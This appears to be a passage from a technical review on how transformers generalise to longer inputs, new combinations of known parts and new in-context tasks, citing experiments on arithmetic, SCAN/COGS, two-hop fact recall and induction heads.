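Abacus embeddings, from McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, work in much the same way. The method writes every number with its digits reversed and labels each digit with its position from the start of its own number, so it needs no padding. After one day of training on a single graphics processor, with numbers of up to 20 digits, models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could still add some 120-digit numbers.

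### How much depends on the random seed

How well a model adds numbers longer than those it trained on can depend heavily on its random initial weights. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in those weights, using the same data in the same order. All ten were perfect within the trained lengths. On longer sums, according to McLeish and colleagues' summary, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits in the best model to 0% at 90 digits in the worst.

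The order of the training data also mattered. Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders and again found large differences, although some initial weights did well with every order. Stronger weight decay helped slightly. Larger models did not solve the problem. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% at 100 digits, better than one with 268 million. Their 98% result shows what training can achieve, but someone who trains a single model could get a much worse one.

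Short sums probably fit too many procedures, so the random seed determines which one the model learns. Later results support this, since the differences between runs shrink when labels already align the digits. McLeish and colleagues found their models consistent enough to report the average of three runs instead of the best of ten. Cho and colleagues report a median, which also describes a typical run, but they selected the saved version of each model by its loss on 200-digit sums. That requires long examples, which would not be available in a real test of extrapolation.

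The seed still matters without such labels. Lee and colleagues trained five models on the same multiplication data, and the models' accuracy on five-digit by six-digit problems varied widely around an average of 31%. The seed also mattered in the 2026 experiments on regular languages by Yang, Veseli and colleagues.

### Running the same layers more times

A looped transformer gets extra steps by applying one block of layers repeatedly, as tiny recursive models do on puzzles. For binary addition, each pass could add every column without carrying, then move all the carries over one column.

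*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* trained such models on only the problem, the answer and the number of passes to run, with no intermediate results. The model had to solve a five-digit problem in five passes and a six-digit problem in six, using the same weights for every pass. This encourages the block to learn a step that it can repeat.

The models were trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols. They computed parity almost perfectly on more than 40 bits, and copied strings and added binary numbers almost perfectly at about 10 symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers failed. For these results, the models were given the correct number of passes. Choosing the pass with the most confident output instead also worked well, especially on tasks such as addition, where further passes leave a finished answer unchanged for a while.

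Looping can also be combined with place labels. When McLeish and colleagues added looping and fed the input back in at every layer, average accuracy on sums longer than those in training rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

More recent work has tested looping on much longer problems. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained tiny looped models on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, such as ((2 + 3) × 4), and reports perfect generalisation to deeper ones. Its longest inputs were about 10,000 tokens, while earlier studies usually stopped at 1,000. However, the tests used 100 problems per depth, and a model that fails on 1% of problems would still solve all 100 correctly 37% of the time.

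### Why looped models eventually fail

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined what happens inside two kinds of looped transformer. The main task gives the model a starting item and a list of relations to follow in order. The models were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, or at most 11 relations.

The first kind, which follows the design in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, keeps the current item in the vector from which it later reads the answer, and applies the next relation to that item on each pass. The second kind stores each new item at the position of the relation that produced it, so the calculation moves along the input. Both keep using their method past the training length, which explains how they can solve longer problems.

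Both also become less reliable as the chain grows. On inputs of 30 tokens, the first kind got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced its vector for the current item with one from the same pass on a 20-token version of the problem, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations were still usable, so most of the failure came from the damaged vector.

In the second kind, an item can remain readable but stop being useful. After extra passes, Liang and colleagues could still decode one early item correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a specific direction to the vector raised the score to 0.698. Extra passes therefore don't guarantee a better answer, because they can make a correct intermediate result less useful.

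Neither kind reliably recovers from mistakes, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks with every step, as it does with every close carry in a long sum. Liang and colleagues found signs that the error rate itself rises with length, which makes the decline steeper.

A correct final answer also does not prove that the model computed every step. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, only the current number's remainder after division by 5 affects the result, so the model does not need to keep the exact number. On tasks that allow such shortcuts, some models generalised to longer inputs even though many of the expected intermediate values were hard to decode.

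### Training on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues left the architecture unchanged and gradually lengthened the training problems. They first trained a model with 14 million parameters and no position encoding on correct reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it on those answers. They repeated this with one more digit each time, and the model was nearly perfect at 100 digits. The same method extended copying and reversing from 10 symbols to more than 120.

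The model was given correct answers only for the initial lengths, but by the end it had trained on almost every length up to 100. It succeeded by making many small extrapolations and training further after each one.

Wrong answers can accumulate in this process because the model trains on its own mistakes. For sums in the ordinary digit order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers shorter than the longest in the batch by more than a set margin. With this filter, models that started from 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

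For multiplication, they also trained five models with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. This voting raised the share of correct training answers on five-digit by six-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. It works because the models make different mistakes, so sensitivity to the random seed is useful here. With both filters, models that began with five-digit numbers multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Without them, accuracy on six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds.

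### Long reasoning in short segments

A chain of thought can also be long without any single input becoming long. In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes a short segment, ends it with a summary of its progress and starts the next segment with only that summary as input. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on difficult Sudoku puzzles by training transformers to imitate a search program that tries a digit and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Each segment had 512 tokens, not counting the summary, which recorded the current state of the search.

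One model was trained only on puzzles that the program solves in at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between 1 and 9 million tokens each. Each of these 100 requires at least about 2,000 segments. If one bad segment is enough to make the model fail a puzzle, fewer than about one segment in 20,000 went wrong.

Smaller models that wrote the whole search as one chain failed on puzzles requiring many more tokens than they had seen in training. A six-layer model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even within that range. Eight layers were enough to fix this, while more precise arithmetic made almost no difference.

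The summaries work so well because a hard Sudoku takes more steps than an easy one but hardly more memory. Every segment therefore stays within the trained length. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer of suitable size can simulate a Turing machine in this way, with segments whose length depends on the machine's memory use, not its running time. The method would help less with adding two very long numbers, because the numbers themselves have to fit into the input.

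### How much of the solution people supply

Most of these changes rely on what people already know about the task. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) dismisses new position encodings and written-out steps as patches that extend the range of input lengths by a factor of two or three at most. Wei also argues that any accuracy below 100% on addition proves that a model has not learned the rule.

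The first claim understates the results, since Abacus embeddings and position coupling both reached at least six times the training length. The second is too strict. In the 100-digit sums that Zhou, Alon and colleagues analysed, more than 90% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, excluding two runs that failed almost entirely. Errors were about as common with carries as without. This looks more like a procedure with occasional errors than like a different rule.

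The labels mark which digits belong together, but the model still has to learn from examples how to add them and when to carry. People use a similar aid when they write numbers in columns. The results therefore show that a transformer can learn the procedure for addition and apply it to much longer numbers once the digits are aligned.

Wei's alternative also has built-in structure. It is a neural cellular automaton, a network in which every cell updates from its neighbours by the same learned rule until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The design suits addition because carries move from one column to the next, but it may not suit tasks that depend on distant parts of the input.

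The objection is more convincing for other tasks, because a label helps a model handle more only of what it describes. Abacus embeddings label digit places, which does not help a model keep track of more items. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 68.6% and FIRE scored 55.3%. When the lists grew to as many as 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings scored 9.7% and FIRE scored 21.4%.

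No one knows in advance which tokens in ordinary language should share a label. Cho and colleagues do not explain how a model could discover such structure itself.

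## Combining known parts in new ways

A person who understands "jump" and "run twice" can follow the command "jump twice" without having heard it before. SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, tests whether a neural network can do the same. The network translates English commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice" should become I_JUMP I_JUMP. In one test, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, while other verbs also appear in longer commands. The test set then uses "jump" in longer commands. Early networks did badly. One explanation, according to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), is that they lacked a strong enough inductive bias to generalise beyond their training distribution.

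In COGS, a benchmark Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a model must translate a sentence into a logical formula that captures its meaning. As Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) explain in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, some of its tests put a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but is an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog." Other tests move a whole structure. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, and the model must then interpret "The pizza in the oven burned," where such a phrase is the subject. Small transformers do well on tests with moved words but poorly on those with moved structures.

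*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) raised similar doubts about large language models. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the behaviour found in that study as "linearized pattern matching". The models seem to match a problem to familiar chains of steps and have no general way to combine the steps.

### What the training data leave open

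The training sentences in COGS do not determine what "the pizza in the oven" means as a subject, because they fit both English and a language in which such phrases have a different logical form as subjects. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training set shows which kinds of parts can combine. By that standard the pizza test is unfair, but the hedgehog test is fair because all simple noun phrases have the same logical form. Jabbar and colleagues called the pizza test ill-posed in 2025. They also found that pretrained language models, whose pretraining data contains the structure, pass it easily.

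Moisio and colleagues reply that the standard is too strict, and that Geiger and colleagues present it sometimes as a sufficient condition and sometimes as a minimum requirement. Even so, Geiger and colleagues' objection changes how to interpret a failure. A model that misreads the pizza sentence may have learned everything in the data and lack only the human preference for treating subjects and objects alike. The failure still matters, because ordinary language is full of such gaps, but it doesn't show that transformers cannot learn the rule.

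Moisio and colleagues suspected that structures looked harder than words in COGS because the dataset contains many different nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. They call the number of ways to build a given kind of phrase its type diversity. "A cat" and "the mice" are built the same way, while "a cat on a mat" adds a second. They added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN. Extra ways of building noun phrases helped models with the moved structures, and type diversity correlated with success about equally for words and structures. The gap between words and structures in COGS therefore seems to come largely from the dataset.

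### More variety or more data

Experiments with images separate the effects of variety and quantity more clearly. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and a training set that pairs each colour with two shapes and each shape with two colours contains only eight of them. Adding more images of those eight did not help the networks with unseen combinations, but adding more colours, shapes and combinations did.

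With enough variety, the networks came to represent an image roughly as the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. Unseen combinations then follow from seen ones:

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} = u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}}$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that when representations add up like this, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. Large pretrained vision models, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they only partly have this structure. The main experiments used ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, but a vision transformer did no better. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version of each network. A similar problem arises when robots have to recombine skills they learned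 separately.

Scale can also help if it brings more variety to the training tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks by adding together a few modules, each a set of network weights, and trained ordinary feed-forward networks on some of the combinations. Sixteen modules allow 560 sets of three. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the predictions for unseen combinations explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and the researchers report an even better trend for transformers.

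They also prove that the number of neurons the general solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination takes far more, so the general solution needs relatively fewer neurons as the number of modules grows. But a network cannot learn a module that never appears in the training tasks, and it generalises poorly if one group of modules never appears together with the rest.

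These results are consistent with the image experiments, because the additional data here contains more combinations. Making a model larger without adding variety to its data is a less reliable way to improve generalisation. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study in which larger pretrained models, after fine-tuning, usually did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse.

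Some apparent successes also come from test tasks that are equivalent to training tasks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to a string of letters and tested them on new sequences. Two different sequences can give the same result. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, sorting the letters before picking out that vowel makes no difference. A model that has learned one of these sequences can therefore answer the other correctly without combining the functions in a new way.

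When the test contained no such equivalents of training sequences, accuracy dropped to nearly zero for models that wrote only the final answer. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they agreed on as little as 1% of inputs. Accuracy also fell when functions appeared in different positions or next to different neighbours than in training, even for models that wrote out every intermediate result. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) add in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that existing tests rarely require models to infer the rules from examples or look for the best explanation, so they leave out much of what people do when they combine ideas.

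The way the parts combine may explain why Redhardt and colleagues saw success and Pruthi and colleagues didn't. A transformer can process colours and shapes, or modules that are added together, in parallel, but each function in a sequence needs the result of the one before.

### Two facts in a single pass

The same difference appears when a transformer combines facts stored in its weights. Suppose it has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To answer when Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step, it has to retrieve Michelle first and then her birth year.

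Wang and colleagues tested whether a transformer could combine facts it had learned separately. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on 273,600 questions that each combined two facts. The questions used only 95% of the facts, and the model saw the other 5% only on their own. After 14,000 training steps, the model fitted its training data but correctly answered fewer than 10% of new questions that combined facts from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them, a delayed generalisation called grokking. Its accuracy on questions that combined two facts from the other 5% stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

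The delayed improvement may happen because looking up two facts in turn requires the model to store less than memorising every answer. Memorising everything takes 40,000 facts plus 273,600 answers, while looking up two facts in turn takes the 40,000 facts plus a second copy of at most 38,000 of them. In the long run, training favours the solution that stores less, partly because of weight decay.

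The second copy is necessary because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues traced the calculation by swapping internal vectors between questions, and found that the first five layers retrieve Michelle and the last three retrieve her year of birth. By then the early layers have already run, so her year of birth must also be stored in the late ones. Training stores a fact in the late layers only if some training question uses it as the second step, and no training question used the held-out facts.

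Comparing two people's ages avoids this problem because the early layers can look up both ages at the same time, and the later layers only have to compare them. After long training, Wang and colleagues' model also compared held-out facts correctly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately. Their model eventually answered correctly when the first step used a held-out fact, but never when the second step did. To see what changed during training, they took the model's internal vector for an entity from one fact and inserted it into a question that reached the same entity by another route. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. It stopped doing so at about the same time as accuracy on new questions rose. The model had learned to represent Michelle in the same way whether it reached her as Barack's wife or as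 someone else's friend.

The second step needs more than a stable representation of Michelle. When the model trains on "Michelle was born in 1964" as a single fact, the early layers already retrieve 1964 and the later layers only pass it on. The later layers therefore don't learn to retrieve the year from an internal vector for Michelle.

### Making stored facts available again

Looping, which helped with longer sums, also helps here, because the second pass can use the same stored facts as the first. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran four layers twice, accuracy on questions made of two held-out facts rose from near chance to 84%, compared with 54% for a Llama-style model. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model scored 66% and the Llama-style model 62%. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also found that sharing weights across repeated layers lets models combine facts they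 had never combined in training.

The remaining errors may occur because the model's input on the second pass is an internal vector for Michelle instead of the embedding of her name. *DiscoLoop* (2026) attributes the errors of an ordinary looped transformer to this mismatch in format. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, two-step reasoning requires training examples that link each entity to itself, such as "Michelle is Michelle". These examples give Michelle similar vectors as an answer and as a subject.

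A standard transformer can also combine facts in new ways if its training data have the right form. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 200 entities and showed the model each individual fact in an extra format. In this format, a placeholder token moved the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step question. Accuracy on held-out combinations then rose from near zero to 100%, without any two-step examples using those facts.

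The model failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the extra format, and partly succeeded when only some of the held-out facts did. Without any two-step questions in training, it could not combine facts. The extra format seems to link facts the model has practised combining with facts it has not. This shows that the architecture does not rule out two-step reasoning about held-out facts, but ordinary text has no placeholders to line facts up in this way.

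Results on ordinary sentences are worse. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. The best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. When asked about people who had only ordinary biographies, GPT-2 models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% to 2% of two-step ones. For Llama-style models, the figures were up to 99% and at most 2%. The models failed on three-step questions about both groups.

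Models trained only on two-step statements that named the friend scored 2%, probably because they never had to find the friend themselves. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on combined facts that include an entity before it can reason about that entity in two steps. Venuto and Venuto's later result suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since their held-out facts never appeared in combination. Karmim and colleagues did not try a special format for the people with ordinary biographies. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

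These failures occur when a model has to recall facts from its weights and answer without writing out intermediate steps. If the model writes "Michelle" before it answers, her name becomes an input token that the early layers can use for another lookup. Reinforcement learning on composed tasks can make models more likely to write such steps.

### Correct inferences and false links

Models sometimes draw conclusions from new facts without being shown how. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open language models on facts about invented people. The models were told where each person lived but were given the language of only 20% of them, and had to predict it for the rest. Further tests used made-up links between facts, such as everyone from a certain country writing code in Java.

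The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, five of them facts and five of them conclusions. Zero means the model always ranked it first. Random ordering would give 4.5, and a model that ranked the conclusions above the facts but ordered the conclusions randomly would average 2.

| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
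|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models were best at the true link, which they had probably already learned in pretraining. But 17 of the 20 results for made-up links were also better than 2, so they usually extended those links to new people too. The models could learn a link from as few as four people per group.

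Huang and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning and trace it to a bias in training. In an attention layer, one matrix produces the values and another turns them into the output. Training these two matrices separately favours a product with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small when the rows follow a common pattern. A simplified example has Alice and Raul as rows and Paris and French as columns:

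$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Alice and Raul both live in Paris and Alice speaks French, but the data do not include whether Raul does. Let $x$ be 1 if he speaks French and 0 if he does not. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if $x = 0$ and 2 if $x = 1$, so a bias towards a small nuclear norm leads the model to infer that Raul speaks French. If the two matrices are merged into one before training, the bias instead favours a small sum of squares, which is lowest at $x = 0$. Consistent with this, a one-layer transformer learned the task with separate matrices and failed with a merged one.

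The calculation is the same if the second column stands for Java, and the numbers contain no information about which link is real and which is accidental. As with the pizza sentence, the training data don't determine the answer, and the same bias produces a good answer in one case and a false one in the other.

### Variable names never seen in training

Logic problems test whether a model can apply a known rule to new symbols. From "If A then B" and "A", it should conclude B, whatever A and B are called. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on such problems, with written steps, and held out 100 tokens to use as new names. The models did well with familiar names but failed when even one name was new. The models had learned never to write the held-out tokens, so they skipped the new name or replaced it with a familiar one.

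When every name is new, there is a further problem. To choose the next token, the network compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors of unused tokens become almost identical during training, so the model can hardly tell one new name from another. For two unused tokens $i$ and $j$, Lazić and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent changes the distance between their vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ by at most this factor:

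$$\lVert W_j^{\text{new}} - W_i^{\text{new}} \rVert \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_j - W_i \rVert$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ the maximum size of the final vector and $p$ the highest probability the model gives either token. As the model learns not to use these tokens, $p$ approaches zero, the factor falls below one and the vectors move together. Weight decay cannot be the whole cause, because in experiments with AdamW, a more common training method, the vectors also became similar without it. This may be because training pushes all unused tokens away from the same outputs.

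Lazić and colleagues added an attention head that copies input embeddings directly to the output stage, which makes it easier for the model to write an unfamiliar name. With enough variety in the training names (up to 9,600), the model could then solve problems with one new name. Problems in which every name was new also required keeping the token vectors distinct, either by freezing them at their random starting values or by resetting them every 100 steps. With the copying head, resetting them only during the first 10,000 steps also worked, except when the model was trained on the smallest set of names (150).

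Freezing or resetting the vectors is a poor choice for a general language model, which benefits from learned embeddings. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes an earlier compromise in which each interchangeable name's vector has a learned part, shared by all such names, and a random part that distinguishes it from the others.

The collapse also occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 reserves 99 tokens for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter version, their vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Fine-tuning the smaller model to 90% accuracy on logic problems took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens as names and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. Most users never encounter this problem, because the tokenizer normally splits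 an unusual variable name into tokens that the model was trained on.

### Splitting the task between calls

A harness can combine the parts outside the transformer. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied one such harness, the recursive language model (RLM). It keeps a long input outside the prompt, and the main model writes code that sends short pieces to further model calls. Each call gets a familiar kind of input, even if the whole task is unlike anything in training.

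They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better on the training tasks but carried less of the improvement over to longer ones. With the RLM harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones. On GraphWalks, a simpler harness that could only run code also did well, because the same short program works for a network of any size. OOLONG requires a judgement about every item, which code alone cannot make, so the RLM's extra model calls were important there.

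The RLM's skills also carried over between subjects. After training to find texts with a similar writing style, it got better at finding similar mathematics problems. The group then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on simpler, artificial versions of the individual calls. On a set of difficult long tasks, this model scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

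As with addition in Python, the success is partly due to the program. The transformer still has to find a good way to divide the task, which is difficult for some tasks but easy for two-fact questions. A harness can prompt the transformer for the name of Zinedine's closest friend, then put that name into a second prompt about when that person was born. In Karmim and colleagues' best GPT-2 result for people with ordinary biographies, 97% of answers were right. If both steps were that accurate and their errors were independent, about 94% of the final answers would be right.

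## Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning means learning a task from the examples in the prompt or recognising one from training. This is hard to settle for a language model because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. Researchers have therefore studied small transformers trained only on artificial functions, where they choose every training task.

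### Fitting a linear function

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on sequences of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$, with a different function $f$ for each sequence. The model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. They then tested it on pairs from a new function.

For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the task is to work out the list of numbers $w$. In two dimensions, the examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 show that $w$ is (3, −2), so the answer for (2, 1) is 4. Garg and colleagues used 20 dimensions. The standard method, least squares, picks the smallest $w$ that fits all the examples. With $k$ random examples in $d$ dimensions, its average squared error, divided by $d$, is

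$$1 - \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{for } k \le d$$

because each example settles one more direction of $w$. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares gets down to 0.5 after 10 examples and to 0 after 20.

The transformer, which had 9.5 million parameters, stayed close to this curve. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Recalling functions from training cannot explain these results, because even the best match among the 32 million functions the model saw would give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

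The model had not learned least squares exactly, however. These are its errors after 40 examples when the prompts differ from those in training:

| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.0006 |
| Example inputs all share one pattern of signs | 0.004 |
| $w$ three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

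Least squares would have no error in any of these rows. The transformer's method works for new functions but depends on inputs being roughly the usual size. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues) found that transformers' squared error on such problems levels off at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude higher than that of simple gradient descent.

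### How induction heads copy a pattern

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning for text is the induction head, which also copies strings without repeated symbols. If the input contains A B C and later A B, the induction head predicts C, using the output of an attention head in an earlier layer.

1. In an early layer, each token attends to the token just before it and adds that token's information to its own vector. The vector at C now also records that B came before.
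2. In a later layer, the final B produces a query that matches any position whose record is B. It therefore attends to C.
3. The head copies C into the final position, which raises C's score as the next token.

The match depends on two tokens being the same, whichever tokens they are, so the procedure also works for sequences that never occurred in training.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small attention-only models on sequences in which some tokens were much more common than others and a stretch of 10 to 19 tokens was repeated. In the test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated stretch was 25 tokens long. A two-layer model suddenly began to copy correctly at around 2,000 training steps, just as the output of its first layer aligned with what its second layer was matching. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were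 common. When the repeated stretches came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the two-layer model failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps.

Song and colleagues switched off 50 induction heads in each of several language models. One task was to sort objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing examples. Accuracy hardly changed when the examples used ordinary labels, but it fell sharply when the labels were arbitrary symbols, much further than it did with 50 random heads switched off. The models could apparently rely on stored knowledge for familiar labels but needed the examples to work out what the symbols meant.

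Llama2-70B relied on these heads to solve school mathematics problems with written steps, even when the problems were worded in the ordinary way. Removing 250 of the heads cut its accuracy from 59% to 1%, while removing 250 random heads cut it to 50%. Song and colleagues suggest that the model needs the heads to copy intermediate results into later steps.

The heads also seem to share a format for passing on information. Swapping the matrices that compute attention scores between induction heads did little harm, but replacing them with matrices from random heads did a lot. A shared format helps explain how a model can chain familiar operations on unfamiliar symbols. It does not make it easy to combine facts stored in the weights, because induction heads work on material already in the prompt.

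Larger models may also have mechanisms other than induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on new artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but still beat chance.

### From a lookup to a general method

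A model trained on a limited set of functions can do well in training by working out which of them it is seeing. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested when a transformer goes beyond this. They trained models on $M$ fixed linear functions with noisy outputs and compared them with two ideal methods:

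$$\hat{w}_{\text{lookup}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-R_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-R_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The lookup averages the known functions, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. $R_i$ is the total squared error of function $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is least squares with an adjustment for noise, and it does not use the list of known functions.

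Suppose the known functions are lines with slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25 and the new line has slope 5. After one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 5$, the lookup estimates a slope of 3 and ridge regression estimates 4. After ten such examples, the lookup still gives 3 and ridge regression gives 4.88.

With eight dimensions and up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the lookup and failed on new functions. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. Further training on the same functions made the model more like the lookup if there were fewer of them than a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though the lookup would have achieved a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, whereas the number of functions needed to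 cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several other settings.

A transformer can also learn a general method and then lose it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The general method was an induction head that averages over the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. If the current state is 4, and state 7 followed six of its ten earlier occurrences, the head gives state 7 a probability of about 60%. The alternative was a circuit that identifies which chain produced the sequence and uses the stored probabilities for that chain.

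With few chains, the model memorised them. Above a certain number of chains, it formed the induction head first but later switched to memorising. Above a second, higher number, it kept the induction head, apparently because it could not store so many chains.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain in October 2026 why the general solution can come first. Their artificial documents each have one of $D$ topics, and each topic has its own probabilities for $K$ words. The general solution counts words in the current document. If a word has occurred $C$ times among the first $t$ words, its estimated probability is $(C+1)/(t+K)$. The amount of training data a model needs to find this rule does not depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more data as $D$ grows. After $N$ documents of $T$ words, an ideal learner's remaining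 excess loss is about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

With 512 topics and 32 words, reducing this to 0.01 takes about 800,000 words of training text, and doubling the number of topics doubles the amount of text needed. Small transformers followed the predicted curves.

According to this theory, any sufficiently capable model eventually specialises with enough data. Raventós and colleagues found that models above their threshold did not return to the lookup, even with four times as much training. Limited capacity may partly explain this, because making their small model wider or deeper raised its threshold. But widening their larger model did not raise its threshold, so capacity may not be the whole explanation.

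### Functions outside the training families

The new functions in Raventós and colleagues' tests came from the same distribution as the training functions. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested functions less like those in training. Their transformer, trained on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, could fit either kind from examples. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. Models could fit waves with frequencies that were fairly rare in training, but failed on frequencies that had hardly ever occurred.

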